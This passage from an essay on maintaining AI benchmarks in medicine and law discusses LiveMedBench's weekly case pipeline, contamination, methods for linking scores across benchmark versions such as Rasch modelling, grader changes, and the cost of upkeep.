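Lundin and colleagues describe building the graph as a one-time effort, which seems optimistic. A physician built it by hand, and someone with similar knowledge would have to work through each revision. The effort shifts from writing questions to maintaining the graph, which is worthwhile for an 80-page handbook that rarely changes, but less so for a cancer guideline with six versions a year.

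Regenerated questions also need to test the details of a change. Zeng and colleagues gave models both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. Models sometimes left out a condition or gave the wrong strength of recommendation. Testing only whether a model recognises that the guidance has changed would miss these errors.

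### Drawing new cases every week

Another method is to keep collecting new questions. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes medical cases each week from four online communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. It began with posts from January 2023 and had 2,756 cases from 38 specialties by the time of the paper.

The pipeline works in four steps:

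1. A program keeps text-only posts on clinical topics that have at least one reply from a verified physician.
2. A language model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice.
3. Another model checks that the story contains more than half of the information needed for an answer. It compares the advice with guidelines and research, and discards the case if they contradict any part of it.
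4. A final check removes cases with details that do not appear in the original discussion.

A model then turns the physician's advice into grading criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total available for good features. If a reply earns 13 of 20 possible points but makes a mistake worth −4, it scores 9/20, or 45%. Two physicians checked 50 cases and approved nearly all of them. The automatic scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for judging single replies.

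GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, at 39.2%. Thirty-two models (84%) scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended than on the full set, by at most about 4 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination of the older cases and to outdated medical knowledge.

Both explanations are plausible, but recent cases may also have been harder. The 38 models were tested on overlapping sets of recent cases, so difficult cases would have lowered most of their scores together. Testing models with later training dates could help separate the explanations. If they also did worse on the same cases, even though those cases predated their training, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

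The team also gave six models access to medical literature for cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B had scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the January cases, and with the literature it scored 15.5% on the January cases. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8% and recovered only to 37.2%. Yan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge explains part of the drop. But the comparison doesn't include older cases, and the literature might have raised scores on those too.

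### The newest cases are also a selection

Using only the newest items reduces contamination but does not make a benchmark representative. Most of what a doctor needs to know this year was also true last year. In NitiBench+, 65% of citations were still current, although the cases go back as far as 1949. A benchmark limited to recent changes would greatly overrepresent new rules.

Recent cases can also reflect the season or the news. A benchmark drawn from January cases will contain more influenza than one drawn from July cases. LiveMedBench averages about 75 cases a month across 38 specialties, or about two per specialty, so monthly scores are far too imprecise for most specialties. Scoring each model only on cases posted after its training also means testing different models on different questions.

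The collection method also leaves gaps. People who describe symptoms on a website may differ from those who visit a clinic, and the text-only rule excludes discussions that depend on a photograph or scan. The check against published evidence probably removes a lot of bad advice. But a refreshed benchmark most needs cases where practice has recently changed, and there the check could remove good advice because most of the literature still supports the old treatment.

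Benchmark makers can reduce these problems by setting the share of each stratum in advance and drawing new cases to match. They can also collect cases over a full year to even out seasonal differences, and keep some older items whose answers are still right. Keeping older items also lets them compare scores between versions.

### Comparing scores across versions

When a benchmark's questions change, the same score can represent a different level of ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face's leaderboard, whose first and second versions used mostly different tests, so their overall ability estimates are not comparable.

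In educational testing, the usual solution is *linking*, which requires the two versions to have something in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two options, shared questions and shared test-takers. Having people sit both versions of a long exam is rarely practical, but researchers can run the same models on both.

Suppose a group of old models averages 72% on the old version of a benchmark and 64% on the new one. The new version appears to be 8 points harder, so a new model that scores 66% on it would correspond to about 74% on the old version. Someone who compared 66% with 72% would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse than the old ones.

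This calculation assumes that every model would lose the same 8 points. Suppose the average came from five old models that lost 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 points. If the new model's loss varies in the same way, a 95% interval for its equivalent score runs from about 67% to 81%, so the estimate of 74% is only a rough guide.

It also assumes that the old models did worse because the new questions were harder. They may have done worse because they didn't know the new rules, or because they had seen the old questions in training. If outdated knowledge explains the whole drop, the new version is no harder for an up-to-date model, and adding 8 points to that model's score is a mistake. Benchmark makers can check for this by linking the versions using only the items whose answers haven't changed.

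#### Is the shift constant?

A constant shift works worst for very strong models, because scores can't exceed 100%. Researchers can instead shift the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. They can also fit a straight line to the old models' scores, which allows the difference between versions to grow or shrink with ability. The table shows all three methods applied to the example, with a slope of 1.3 for the line.

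| Score on the new version | Old-version equivalent, constant shift | Equivalent, log-odds shift | Equivalent, sloped line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 74% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| 84% | 92% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| 95% | 103% | 96.5% | 95.8% |

The methods give similar results near the old models' average. Further away, they differ by several points, and the constant shift eventually produces an impossible score.

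The slope of 1.3 is realistic. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in ordinary percentages, so gaps between models were wider on the new test. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98, so the change was close to a constant shift. Costa also examined two versions of a test that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The slope was 1.21 even on a logarithmic scale, so a constant shift didn't fit well.

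Six or seven models are too few to establish whether the shift is constant. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 23 to 31 models, if they varied as much as those in the two comparisons. Few specialised benchmarks have results for that many models on both versions.

#### Linking through shared questions

Shared questions allow a more direct comparison. If 300 of 1,000 items appear unchanged in both versions, anyone can compare old and new models on those 300. To place the other items on the same scale, researchers can use the *Rasch model*, which gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

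P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Researchers fix the difficulties of the shared items, use them to estimate the new models' abilities, and then use those abilities and the models' answers to estimate the difficulties of the new items. The method assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, which may not hold for a model trained only on tax law.

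The shared items also have to suit the ability of the models being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a fixed set measures a model's ability poorly if the model lies outside the range of those used to build the set. If a new model answers all 300 shared questions correctly, its score shows only that it is very good. The shared set therefore needs some items that are too hard for the old models. Keeping the set private is also safer, because contamination would distort every later comparison.

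#### When the grader changes

Changing the grading model can make old and new scores incomparable even if the questions stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automatic essay marking, found that upgrading a grader within the same model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the study's five shifts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores after a change of grader only if the new grader is uniformly stricter or more lenient. If the new grader ranks the answers differently, the old answers need regrading. If it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, it should not be used.

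### Version numbers, retirement and upkeep

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for publishing benchmark updates. If old models' scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking is stable, the benchmark's makers can present the versions as one linked series and report the evidence. Otherwise, starting a new series is safer.

Version numbers can help readers distinguish corrections from larger changes. A move from 2.1 to 2.2 might mean that the makers had corrected reference answers, while 3.0 would mean that they had changed the questions, their proportions or the grader. If the makers save every model's answers, they can regrade them with a corrected answer key without running the models again. This is useful because companies withdraw old models. *LLM Judges as Raters* lost access to one during the study. Models that anyone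 can download are safer choices for linking scores across versions.

Benchmark makers also need to decide in advance when to retire a question. Good reasons are that the question has leaked, or that its answer is out of date and the question would make no sense with a date added. If a score is meant to represent the field, it is a poor reason that most models now answer the question correctly, because removing such questions filters the benchmark by difficulty again. The makers can archive each retired question with the reason for its removal and replace it with one from the same stratum.

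NitiBench+ prepared for leaks by dividing its items into 500 for a private test, 498 for public use and 672 in reserve. But the reserve alone can't supply a new test with the same balance across fields of law. The private test takes 29 or 30 items from each of 17 fields, and securities and finance had only 56 in total. That left at most 27 for the public set and the reserve together, so a new test would need new items in that field.

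Upkeep may take a moderate amount of expert time. If the rule behind 5% of 1,000 items changes each year, and wording-only amendments are as common as in NitiBench+, a program would flag about 90 items a year. An expert could review them in 45 hours at half an hour each, though writing replacements would take longer. Running the models is also fairly cheap. At the prices Akarajaradwong and colleagues report, one run of the 500-item test with the search tool costs about $870 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $67 for GPT-6.1 Sol, before grading.

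Finding someone who will keep paying for updates is harder. Researchers get much more credit for publishing a benchmark than for checking it five years later. Jiang and colleagues found that none of their five benchmarks had received systematic updates, although two of them each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024. A company can fund the work if the benchmark brings it customers, but outsiders may then depend on that company. For example, the NitiBench+ collection of dated laws is not public, so nobody else can run the search test.

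AI developers can afford to keep a benchmark up to date, but they also have an interest in which questions stay. Hospitals, law firms and regulators have a better reason to want correct answers, and could share the cost. Organisations that write guidelines could reduce the cost for everyone by publishing a machine-readable list of changed recommendations with each new version.
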